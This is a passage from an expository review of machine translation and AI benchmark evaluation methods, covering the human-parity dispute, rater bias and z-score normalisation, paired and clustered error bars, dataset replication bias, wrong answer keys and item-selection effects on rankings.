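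Five people ranked the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's for 503 sentences. They read each article in order and could see the neighbouring source sentences. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that estimates strength from wins and losses. On text originally in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher than Microsoft's, 1.94 to 1.20. On text originally in English, Microsoft's scored higher, 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

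Two of the raters were professional translators and three were language-technology researchers. On the Chinese originals, the professionals rated the human translation 1.05 points higher, while the researchers rated it 0.38 points higher, which was not a significant difference. The professionals also agreed with one another more often, but with so few raters, one unusual person could account for much of the difference between the groups.

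Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's own crowd ratings with a regression that controlled for sentence length and differences between raters. For originally Chinese sentences, the human translation scored about 5 points higher on the 100-point scale, and the difference was significant when the model included only those sentences. For originally English sentences, it had no such lead. This is the most direct evidence against the parity claim, because the reanalysis keeps the original raters, the slider and the isolated sentences, and changes only which sentences are counted.

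### How much the re-evaluations refute

Microsoft's claim was correct by its own definition, because its evaluation found no significant difference. The re-evaluations refute the broader interpretation that readers of Chinese news would find the machine's translations as good as a professional's. Läubli and colleagues note that their experiment was not a direct replication and that a different outcome need not mean either team had made an error.

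The argument is somewhat circular, because Läubli and colleagues assumed from the start that the human translation was better and asked which protocol would show it. Producing the expected winner does not make a protocol more accurate. Their changes have reasons that do not depend on the result, since news readers read whole articles and a Chinese–English system is meant for Chinese text, but separate evidence about quality would help.

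In the two teams' joint paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) counted errors in a human and a machine translation of 150 sentences. They found at least one error in 81 sentences of the human translation and 118 of the machine translation. One researcher did all the counting, in random order and without knowing which translation was which.

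They also ordered a second professional translation, which an editor had polished heavily for fluency. This translation had errors in 103 of the 150 sentences, often because the editing had dropped information. Raters preferred it to the machine translation by 50% to 41% when judging the accuracy of whole articles, a difference that is not significant. Whether the machine had reached parity on accuracy therefore depended partly on which human translation it was compared with.

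The experiments involved few raters and one language pair, but WMT's results for English–Czech point the same way. In 2018 a machine system significantly outscored the human translation. In 2019 the organisers used only original source texts and gave raters document context, and the human translation significantly outscored the same system. The test texts were also new, so the protocol may not be the only cause of the reversal. Stricter evaluation does not always favour human translators. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) rejected WMT 2019's claims of parity and super-human performance, except for parity on English–German.

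### Professional error annotation

These disputes were about how machines compare with people, but the choice of raters also changes how machines rank against each other. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-rate ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs from WMT's 2020 competition. The translators marked up to five errors per segment using MQM. A major error counted for 5 penalty points, most minor errors for 1, and an unusable translation for 25.

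WMT's own ratings came from crowd workers for Chinese–English and from researchers and translators for English–German. Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a second group of professionals score the translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6, to separate the effect of the raters from that of the method. The table shows how some of the translations ranked under each protocol. WMT rated only nine of the ten Chinese–English sets.

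| Translation | WMT | Crowd, simple scale | Professionals, simple scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English–German, Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| English–German, eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Chinese–English, Human-B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English, VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Chinese–English, THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

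The two groups of professionals shared no members and used different methods, yet they produced almost the same ranking. The crowd workers used the same simple scale as one of these groups but disagreed widely with it. These comparisons suggest that expertise mattered more than error marking. Part of the disagreement may be due to chance, because each segment had one crowd rating but three professional ones.

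Some of these reversals involved systems that were far apart. By the professionals' count, Human-B had 28% fewer error points than VolcTrans, but WMT ranked Human-B last and VolcTrans first. WMT's Chinese–English raters compared each translation with a human reference, without seeing the source. This method may penalise a correct translation for wording that differs from the reference.

MQM also involves arbitrary choices. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5, which gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. Another weight could reorder close systems. For example, three Chinese–English machine systems had between 5.13 and 5.20 error points per segment, with different mixtures of major and minor errors.

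### When raters differ in severity

Even when the raters are suitable, how work is divided among them can decide a close comparison. Suppose the correct average scores are 72 for system A and 70 for system B. One rater scores every translation 10 points too low, and another scores every translation 10 points too high. If the harsh rater handles 60% of A's translations and 40% of B's, and the lenient rater handles the rest, A averages 70 and B averages 72. B would stay ahead if the same people rated more translations in the same proportions.

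Converting scores to z-scores is meant to correct for strict and lenient raters by measuring each score against the rater's own average. This works if all raters see a similar mix of good and bad translations. Otherwise it can create an error where there was none. Suppose two raters would give any translation the same score. The first scores system A at 72 and an excellent human translation at 90, and the second scores system B at 70 and a poor system at 50. A is now 9 points below its rater's average and B is 10 points above, so B appears better even though A's raw score was higher.

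Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, tested whether this happens in practice. She recalculated 46 WMT rankings from 2018 to 2020 after removing some translations from the data. If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, the order of the remaining systems should not change. The table shows how many rankings changed. Significance groups are sets of systems that WMT treats as tied.

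| Removed from the data | Isolated sentences: order changed | Isolated sentences: groups changed | Document context: order changed | Document context: groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

The rankings with document context were far less stable, although WMT had introduced context to fix the problems that the parity dispute exposed. Each task contained about 100 segments. Nearly every task included every system when the segments were isolated sentences, but whole documents took up too much space for that, so the mix of systems varied between tasks. For English–Lithuanian in 2019, the systems MSRA-MASS-c and online-A each appeared in 44 tasks. The human translation was in 29 of MSRA-MASS-c's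 tasks but only 19 of online-A's, so its high scores lowered MSRA-MASS-c's z-scores more often.

Knowles also kept the human translations in the data but lowered their scores, to simulate a weaker set of competitors. In the 2020 Chinese–English ranking, VolcTrans had been significantly better than every other system. As the human scores fell, it lost its significant lead and then dropped in rank, although its own ratings had not changed.

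These simulations show how sensitive a ranking is, but not which version is correct. Most changes were small, such as two adjacent systems swapping places. Context rankings had another weakness, since raters scored different systems on different documents and some documents were harder to translate.

### What a shared set of translations reveals

In ordinary campaigns, a rater who gives low scores may be strict or may have received poor translations. In 2022, WMT had all raters in six language pairs score a common *calibration set* of up to 100 segments, in addition to their other work. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, used the calibration sets to compare raters who had scored the same material.

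Raters differed widely in how they used the 100-point scale. Among those who scored English–Japanese translations, one never gave less than 52, while most gave some scores below 25. Another put nearly all scores close to 33, 67 or 100, where the slider had labelled marks. In earlier years the slider had marks at 25, 50 and 75, and raters who used only a few values gave scores near those marks instead.

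A z-score corrects for a rater's average and spread, but not for these habits, and it can even magnify them. One rater gave every segment a score between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. After conversion, a one-point difference from this rater equals 1.3 standard deviations, the same as a 26-point difference from a rater whose scores have a standard deviation of 20, so an accidental slip of the mouse by the first rater has the same effect as a strong opinion from the second.

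Knowles and Lo also studied how the quality of nearby sentences affects a score. WMT inserts deliberately spoiled translations to check raters' attention. When people rated the same sentence again after seeing spoiled translations of earlier sentences in the document, they tended to give it a slightly lower score. Placing more spoiled sentences in one system's documents could therefore disadvantage that system. By contrast, a weak competitor in the same task raises the other systems' z-scores.

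### Comparing two translations side by side

Showing a rater both translations at once should remove some rating errors, because the same person judges both by the same standard. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, using ten pairs of translations that an automatic metric rated as similar in quality. The same three professional translators judged each translation under three protocols: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors.

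| Measure | Language pair | One at a time | Side by side, errors | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between raters | English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties | Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties | English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

(Agreement is on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.)

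When two translations contained the same error, raters who saw one translation at a time often marked it in only one of them. For Chinese–English, they marked shared errors consistently 27% of the time, compared with 67.5% when raters saw both translations side by side. Such inconsistency creates false differences between translations, which probably explains why ties were rarer when raters saw one at a time.

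Nine of the ten pairs had the same winner under all three protocols. The exception was Online-A and Online-Y, two English–German systems. Online-A was significantly better under both error-marking protocols. When raters only chose the better translation, they declared many ties, and Online-Y had a slight lead that was not significant.

The size of a lead was less stable than its direction. A human German translation led GPT-4 by 0.08 standardised points (a significant difference) when raters saw one translation at a time, but by only 0.01 when they marked errors side by side. GPT-4's score barely depended on the translation shown beside it. It scored −0.29 next to Online-W and −0.31 next to the human translation (lower is better).

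This is encouraging evidence that verdicts on moderately close pairs hold when the protocol changes, but not all ten pairs were close. The raters found highly significant differences in several pairs that the metric could not separate, and when they marked errors they reversed the metric's order in six of the ten. Song and colleagues also used the same raters throughout, so a preference those raters share, such as a taste for literal translation, would produce the same winner each time. The one-at-a-time ratings dated from 2023 and the others from 2024, so the raters may have changed their habits in between.

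### Several outputs on one screen

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol that shows raters up to four translations of a document on one screen. Raters mark major and minor errors in each translation and then score it from 0 to 100. The main experiment, published in July 2026, used English–Japanese translations from nine machine systems and one human, plus two duplicates to check consistency. Professional translators saw one to four outputs per screen.

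| Outputs per screen | Seconds per segment | Average disagreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points |

Rating with three outputs per screen took 31% less time than rating with one, presumably because the rater reads the source once for all three. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three. They found hardly any difference in scores between positions on the screen, unlike many of the order-swap experiments with AI judges. This may be because their raters did not have to pick a winner and could change earlier scores.

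Neighbouring outputs affected the scores slightly. A translation lost about half a point on average when it appeared with stronger competitors. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the number of outputs per screen and on whether the researchers measured the competition by its best score or its average. With three outputs, the two estimates were 0.6 and 1.4.

### Whether half a point matters

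Some pairs of systems differ by half a point or less. Zouhar and colleagues call the practical effect of these biases negligible, partly because they take the differences between systems to be larger than that. The table shows the average scores with one and three outputs per screen, and each translation's lead over the next when there were three.

| Source of translation | One per screen | Three per screen | Lead over next |
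|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 83.2 | 0.6 |
| Algharb | 80.1 | 82.6 | 1.3 |
| Human | 75.5 | 81.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude 4 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 0.8 |
| Command A MT | 76.5 | 78.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.5 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 70.9 | 76.1 | 0.1 |
| Online-B | 72.4 | 76.0 | 5.2 |
| Yolu | 66.4 | 70.8 | 6.3 |
| Laniqo | 58.0 | 64.5 | – |

Mistral Medium leads Online-B by 0.1 points, and Gemini leads Algharb by just over half a point. Six of the nine leads are smaller than 1.4 points, the highest estimate of the effect. With four outputs per screen, two leads are below half a point, including Gemini's, which is 0.1.

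However, a loss of half a point changes the gap between two systems only if one of them faces strong competitors more often. If Mistral Medium appeared with strong competitors on 60% of its screens and Online-B on 40%, the bias would be 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 points, enough to erase only the smallest lead in the table. Even with an effect of 1.4 points, the bias would be only 0.28 points.

Zouhar and colleagues chose the outputs on each screen at random, so imbalances should be smaller than this. If each system appears on 38 screens, one per document, and has a 50% chance of facing strong competitors on each, the difference between two systems in how often they face strong competitors has a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points. Multiplied by half a point, that adds a chance error of about 0.06 points to the gap. Random selection still leaves a small asymmetry. A system never competes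 with itself, so the better of two systems faces slightly weaker competitors, which exaggerates its lead but does not reverse it.

The researchers' conclusion therefore holds for their own design, though not because of the size of the gaps. It would not hold for a campaign that showed systems mainly alongside others of similar strength. A mid-ranked system placed in the strong group could then lose the full half point relative to a close rival in the weak group.

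The number of outputs per screen affected scores more than which outputs were shown together. Average scores across the ten sources were 72.9 with one output per screen, 79.7 with two and about 77 with three or four. Most of this shift cancels out when every system has the same layout, but scores from different layouts are not comparable. For example, Claude 4 scored higher with two outputs per screen (81.2) than Gemini did with one (80.4), although Gemini led under every layout.

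Some of the shift did not cancel out. Command A MT led the human translation by one point when raters saw one output at a time, but the human translation led by 3.2 points when they saw three. Raters may notice a machine's errors more easily next to a better translation, as in Song and colleagues' experiment. Chance could also plausibly explain the reversal, because there were only 97 segments and raters typically disagreed by 17 to 20 points about the same translation.

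### Balancing the work and anchoring the scale

Shuffling is the easiest remedy, but in a small campaign chance can still divide the work unevenly among raters. *Balanced assignment* prevents this. In Freitag and colleagues' study, every rater who received a document rated all ten translations of it, so a harsh rater lowered all ten scores by about the same amount, and a difficult document affected all ten systems. Song and colleagues used a similar design.

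The drawback is that a rater who reads ten translations of the same article may tire or stop paying attention, and only a few long documents fit in each task. Knowles suggests at least having every system rated on the same subset of documents. WMT's organisers did this for several language pairs in 2022, using excerpts of about ten segments instead of full documents.

Where full balance is too expensive, the organiser can have all raters score a shared calibration set, estimate each rater's severity from it, and adjust their other scores accordingly. The calibration set takes up a smaller share of the work when each person rates more. In 2022 the median English–Chinese rater scored 3,600 further segments, so a calibration set of 100 was under 3% of the work. For English–Japanese the median was 800, and the calibration set took 11%. The adjustment assumes that each rater is equally strict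 on the calibration set and on other material, which may not hold if the calibration set is unusually good or bad.

*Anchored scales* attach a description to each range of scores. In Contrastive ESA, for example, 65–80 means a translation that needs light proofreading, and raters can choose only multiples of five. Zouhar and colleagues tested this version with one output shown at a time and compared it with the older protocol. Average disagreement between raters fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but each segment took 167 seconds instead of 151, and the ranking was no more stable. The new version also had clearer instructions and a tutorial, so the anchors may not explain all of the drop in disagreement. Anchors should reduce differences in how severely raters score, but they can't correct for a rater overlooking an error.

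Raters also learn what to expect as they work. Someone who gives the first translation 90 may later see much better ones and wish to lower that score. Contrastive ESA lets raters return to earlier screens, and WMT's interface has let them change scores within a document in some campaigns since 2020. Knowles and Lo cite an experiment by Roman Grundkiewicz and colleagues in which raters agreed more when they could see the whole document and revise their scores, though they took longer and showed some signs of fatigue.

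### Re-annotation

Rating the same outputs again is the most direct check on a close result, but what it can reveal depends on what changes between rounds. Microsoft's three rounds on sample 1 used the same sentences, the same protocol and nearly the same raters. Combo-6 led by 0.070 in the first round and trailed by about 0.01 in the next two, which shows how much a small lead can vary by chance. To find a bias that all the raters share, the organiser has to change the pool of raters or the protocol.

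A reversed ranking is hard to explain when a re-evaluation changes everything at once, as the WMT20 re-evaluation did when it replaced crowdworkers with linguists. Toral and colleagues' reanalysis of the crowd ratings and Läubli and colleagues' comparison of sentences with articles are more informative because each changed only one element. An organiser with a limited budget could do the same for the few pairs of systems close enough for a plausible bias to reverse their order.

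The choice of which results to check can introduce bias. Researchers re-examined the parity claim because it was surprising, and WMT20's organisers re-rated a pair because most metrics disagreed with the crowdworkers' ratings. If people re-rate only the verdicts they doubt, they correct surprising errors but miss those that match their expectations. They can avoid this by deciding which close pairs to re-annotate before the results are known, using a rule such as every pair with a lead below one point.

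## Which test items are chosen

An evaluation covers only a sample of the inputs that matter, so even if every rating is correct, a different sample might put the other system ahead. The difference between samples may come from chance or from bias in how the organisers selected the items.

On a fixed test set, chance error is easy to mistake for a real difference because it can recur on every rerun. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) imagines 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If each model gives the same answers every time, B will lead by two on every rerun. But a model's total typically varies by about 5 from one set of 100 such questions to another, so B's lead could easily be luck. The choice of questions matters unless they are the only ones anyone cares about, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public.

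*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies this reasoning to public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs for AI agents to fix, 13 models share the leading tier once the analysis accounts for the choice of tasks. The top score also tends to be too high, because a model reaches first place partly through tasks that happen to suit it. Correcting for this lowers the leader's score on LiveBench's 140 language tasks from 69.8 to 67.9.

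### Scoring both systems on the same items

If A and B answer different questions, one of them may get the easier set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. Over *n* questions, the average difference has the variance

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

The covariance is positive when the two systems tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and zero when they answer separate sets.

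Suppose A gets 90% of 1,000 questions right and B gets 91%. The variance of a single right-or-wrong score is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.090 for A and 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.082 for B. The table shows how the precision of B's one-point lead depends on the correlation between the two systems' scores. The last column assumes that B's true lead is also one point.

| Questions | Only A right | Only B right | Standard error | Chance that B scores higher |
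|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets | – | – | 1.31 points | 78% |
| Same set, correlation 0.2 | 64 | 74 | 1.17 points | 80% |
| Same set, correlation 0.5 | 38 | 48 | 0.93 points | 86% |
| Same set, correlation 0.9 | 4 | 14 | 0.42 points | 99% |

B leads by ten questions in every row. With a correlation of 0.2, the systems differ on 138 questions, and B's lead of 74 to 64 could easily be due to chance. With a correlation of 0.9, they differ on only 18, and B's lead of 14 to 4 is statistically significant.

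Wang measured paired differences for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, when each model answers each question once, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the variance of one model's score. For a model at 90% on 1,000 questions, this gives the difference a standard error of 0.95 points, close to the row for a correlation of 0.5, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

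When more than two systems are compared, the risk of a false lead grows with the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired analysis to any number of models and applies it to six models and 1,497 questions. Six models make 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false differences on average.

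Pairing cannot correct a biased pool of questions. If the organisers took most of the questions from a field in which B is strong, the test would favour B even though both systems answered the same questions, and a high correlation between their scores would only make B's lead look more certain.

### Related questions and repeated runs

The formula above treats the questions as independent, but many tests contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A system that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong at once. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which for a paired comparison are

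standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) ]² )

where d_ic is the difference between the two systems' scores on question *i* of passage *c*, and d̄ is the average difference. If one system's advantage runs through a whole passage, the terms for that passage add up before the formula squares them, and the standard error grows. If the differences within a passage are unrelated, they mostly cancel.

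The clustered standard error for Anthropic models' scores on DROP was 1.34 points, while the ordinary formula gave 0.44. DROP's 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Language models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If a model answers each of *n* independent questions *K* times, the variance of its average score is

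(variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance between runs is 1/6. Answering each question four times halves the total variance, but even unlimited runs can remove only two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

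Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce the variation between runs. In the same example, setting it to zero removes that variation, but the model then always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for a single run at the normal temperature, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

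Repeated runs help most in paired comparisons, where Wang found that variation between runs is usually larger than variation between questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half of the problems need to differ by 11 points for significance under an unpaired test and by 8 under a paired one. A paired test that also averages over many runs can detect a difference of 2 to 4 points. Some developers calculate error bars from reruns alone, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

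### Sampling texts for human raters

When raters cannot read a whole test set, the organisers have to choose part of it. For some years, the organisers of the WMT translation competition drew a separate sample for each system, and some language pairs had so few ratings that two systems could have no rated sentences in common. *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Lo and Knowles, 2023) compares ways of drawing the sample. It scores the translations with automatic metrics, so that each sample's ranking can be compared with the ranking on the full test set without the effect of disagreement between raters.

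The proposed method takes the same proportion of every document. If the budget covers 40% of the text, raters see a continuous passage covering about 40% of each document, and the same passages for every system. When WMT had sampled whole documents, the order of at least two systems differed from the full ranking in 34 of 43 cases, as measured by the metric chrF. In a typical simulation of the proposed method, the order differed in 20 of the 43 cases.

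Much of that improvement may come from rating every system on the same text. WMT had already done this in 2022 with its ten-segment excerpts. For that year, the proposed method typically changed 8 of the 12 rankings, as many as WMT's own samples did.

The proposed method did represent long documents better. In the Ukrainian–Czech test set, documents with at least 50 segments made up 19% of the text, but only 4% of WMT's ten-segment excerpts came from them. The proposed method restored the share to 19%. A system that loses track of names or terms in long texts would have an unfair advantage in WMT's sample. Lo and Knowles could not measure that advantage because their metrics score each segment without its context.

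### A replicated image test

The way organisers select items can also create score differences that look like differences in ability. The best-known case involves ImageNet, a collection of photographs that image classifiers sort into 1,000 classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every classifier did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The overall ranking hardly changed, but the model in fourth place moved to first and the model in first fell to third. These two models had been 0.4 points apart on the original test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

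Recht and colleagues suspected that accuracy dropped this much because the new images were slightly harder. The models could also have adapted to the old test images, but they thought this unlikely, partly because the newer models, which had had more opportunity to adapt, lost less accuracy.

They had tried to prevent this by matching the images on *selection frequency*, the share of crowd workers who agree that an image shows the object named in its label. Images with a high selection frequency are easier for classifiers. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching itself could introduce a bias, because only about ten workers had judged each image and the measured frequencies therefore contained chance error.

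Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. The coins in the first pile always land heads, and those in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but each still has only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip.

The new images came from a pool of Flickr photographs, many of which were poor examples of their class. Among photographs that seven or eight of ten workers accepted, those from this pool were more likely than those from ImageNet to be worse images that had scored too high by chance. The workers' errors averaged out to zero across the pool, but choosing images by their measured scores turned those errors into a bias.

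In a simplified model from the paper, asking more workers about each image reduces this bias, but adding more images does not. With *n* workers per image, the new test set is a mixture of the intended images and ordinary images from the pool, in the ratio *n* to *k*, where *k* depends on the pool. If *k* is 4, ten workers per image give a set with 71% intended images and 29% ordinary pool images.

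Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new workers about each image. The new images' average selection frequency was 80.7%, lower than ImageNet's 85.2%, whereas the original measurements had put it slightly higher (73% against 71%). Correcting for this difference and for the remaining noise reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 (±1.5). About 70% of the apparent loss of ability therefore came from how the images had been selected.

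The bias made the test harder for every model and did not reverse the ranking of a particular pair, but it did affect comparisons slightly. Recht and colleagues had found that each point of difference between models on the old test became about 1.1 points on the new one. After the correction, the figure was 1.01 points, so the newer models' apparent advantage on new images may also have come from the selection.

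### Wrong answer keys near the ceiling

As scores approach 100%, most questions stop helping to distinguish two systems because both get them right. In the example above with a correlation of 0.9, only 18 of the 1,000 questions separate A from B. If the answer key were wrong on 3% of the questions, the 30 faulty questions would be enough to outweigh those 18.

A wrong key does not always favour one system. If it marks both down equally, it only narrows the gap. Suppose, however, that A answers 98% of the correctly keyed questions correctly and B answers 97%. On the 3% with a wrong key, A gives the key's wrong answer 10% of the time and B gives it 50% of the time. Their scores are

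A: 0.97 × 98% + 0.03 × 10% = 95.4%

B: 0.97 × 97% + 0.03 × 50% = 95.6%

and a larger test with the same rate of errors would put B ahead even more reliably.

Some models reproduce errors in the answer key more often than others. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change the rankings on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a smaller image test, but the researchers calculated that a modest increase in the share of mislabelled images would have reversed the order of some pairs of models.

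A strong model can also lose points for correct answers when the test's labels are wrong. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) examines a test in which systems choose the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. On 211 items whose labels reviewers had changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5 under the new labels.

Corrections have changed other rankings considerably. About 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a school maths test, are invalid. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after the test was revised. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) covers systems that turn questions into database queries, and corrections moved 16 of these systems by an average of five places.

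Truong and colleagues also developed a way to find bad questions without reading the whole test. If a test measures a single ability, models with high overall scores should do better on every question than models with low scores. Their method flags questions where the opposite happens, and experts then check them. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. The expert check matters because a sound question can also break the pattern if it requires a skill that the rest of the test does not. Deleting such questions automatically would penalise the systems that have that skill.

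### Whose failures the auditors check

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined six benchmarks in current use. Of 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, they attributed 63% to faulty questions or reference answers, 31% to the grading, and only 6% to the model itself. The table shows average accuracy on four of the benchmarks before and after the corrections.

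| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini on PHYBench and UGPhysics, but the audit may have favoured GPT-5.6 Sol. To save time, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by that model had been marked wrong, and they removed the faulty ones. Faulty questions on which only Gemini lost points therefore stayed in the test. The new leads are also tiny. Each model answered PHYBench's 87 remaining questions four times, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini is one answer out of 348.

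On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the physicists also reviewed questions other than the ones GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and the order of these three models stayed the same. Two models with closer scores did switch places on CMT-Benchmark, where Kimi K3, an open model, led GPT-5.6 Sol by 61.5% to 61.0% before the corrections and trailed it by 84.2% to 87.2% afterward.

### Choosing harder texts

When systems score near the top of a test, one response is to make the test harder. For WMT's 2025 competition, Kocmi and colleagues used sentinel-src-25, a program that predicts how well systems will translate a text by analyzing only the source. They averaged its predictions for the paragraphs in each document, kept the documents estimated to be hardest and removed garbled texts by hand. They applied this *difficulty sampling* to news, speech and social media, but had too little material for the other domains.

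Speech was the hardest domain, and literature, which was not filtered, was the easiest. The speech transcripts also contained speech-recognition errors, so this difference does not show that the filter worked. A lower score also does not mean that a test separates systems better. When accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong score rises from 0.30 to 0.49. By Wang's rule, a test of the same size would then separate two systems more clearly only if the gap between them grew by more than about 60%.

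WMT's domains differ in more than difficulty, so their results cannot show whether this happened, but the replicated image tests allow a comparison. Recht and colleagues also built a new version of CIFAR-10, on which a one-point gap between models on the original test became about 1.7 points. For a model that fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, the standard deviation rose by a factor of 1.4, less than the gaps did, so the harder images separated models somewhat better. On ImageNet, the gaps and the standard deviation both grew by a factor of about 1.1, so the harder test had no clear advantage.

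Sentinel-src-25 does not use the competing systems' translations, so it cannot single out texts that one of them translates badly. It may still favour some systems indirectly, because it was trained on the quality of earlier translations. A new system that shares the weaknesses of earlier ones could do worse on the texts Sentinel-src-25 selects.

### Keeping the items that models fail

The risk of bias is greater when organisers build a test from the failures of particular systems. Suppose systems A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both fail the same 60, and each fails 40 that the other gets right. If the organisers keep only the 100 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although they are equally good. If they keep the 140 that at least one of the two failed, both score 29%. The 140-question test could still be unfair to a third system that resembles A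 or B.

Choosing items that models fail also selects items with wrong answer keys, because a correct answer to such an item is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, where 11.1% of the labels are wrong. It tested 103 classifiers, including a main group of 66 trained with ImageNet's labels. Of the images that all 66 failed, 61% had a wrong label. This set contained about a fifth of the mislabelled images, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

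The benchmark ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model failed even after zooming in on many parts of them. Guo found that 32% of its images from ImageNet had no correct answer among those the benchmark accepts. Correcting the answers moved models in the top ten by up to two places, which matters little for a broad ranking but could change which of two closely ranked models someone chooses. Selecting images that a model failed does not always leave this many wrong answers in the finished test. ImageNet-A also began with such images, but people then selected clear pictures, and its label error rate of about 10% is no higher than ImageNet's.

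Organisers can check whether their selection has favoured a system by also comparing the systems on items they did not select. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs in software, scores the agents on a chosen set of bugs. It also counts every bug that each model tried to fix, including those outside the set, and this count ranked the models in the same order. This makes a strong selection bias less likely, but the count includes attempts that may have fixed nothing, so it partly measures how many changes a model tries to make.

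Finding wrong answer keys requires checking the items. Guo started with 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers in the main group had failed. Guo kept only those for which two independent relabellings confirmed the original label as the only correct one. After this filtering, other models' accuracy rose from 22% to 44%, so the remaining images were still hard. But only 444 images remained, which gives a score of 44% a standard error of 2.4 points.

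## Live leaderboards: who is compared, how often and by whom

Visitors to a live leaderboard ask whatever they like and judge the answers, whereas a fixed test set contains only questions its organisers chose. The leaderboard's results therefore depend on who visits, which models the site shows them and which votes the operators count.

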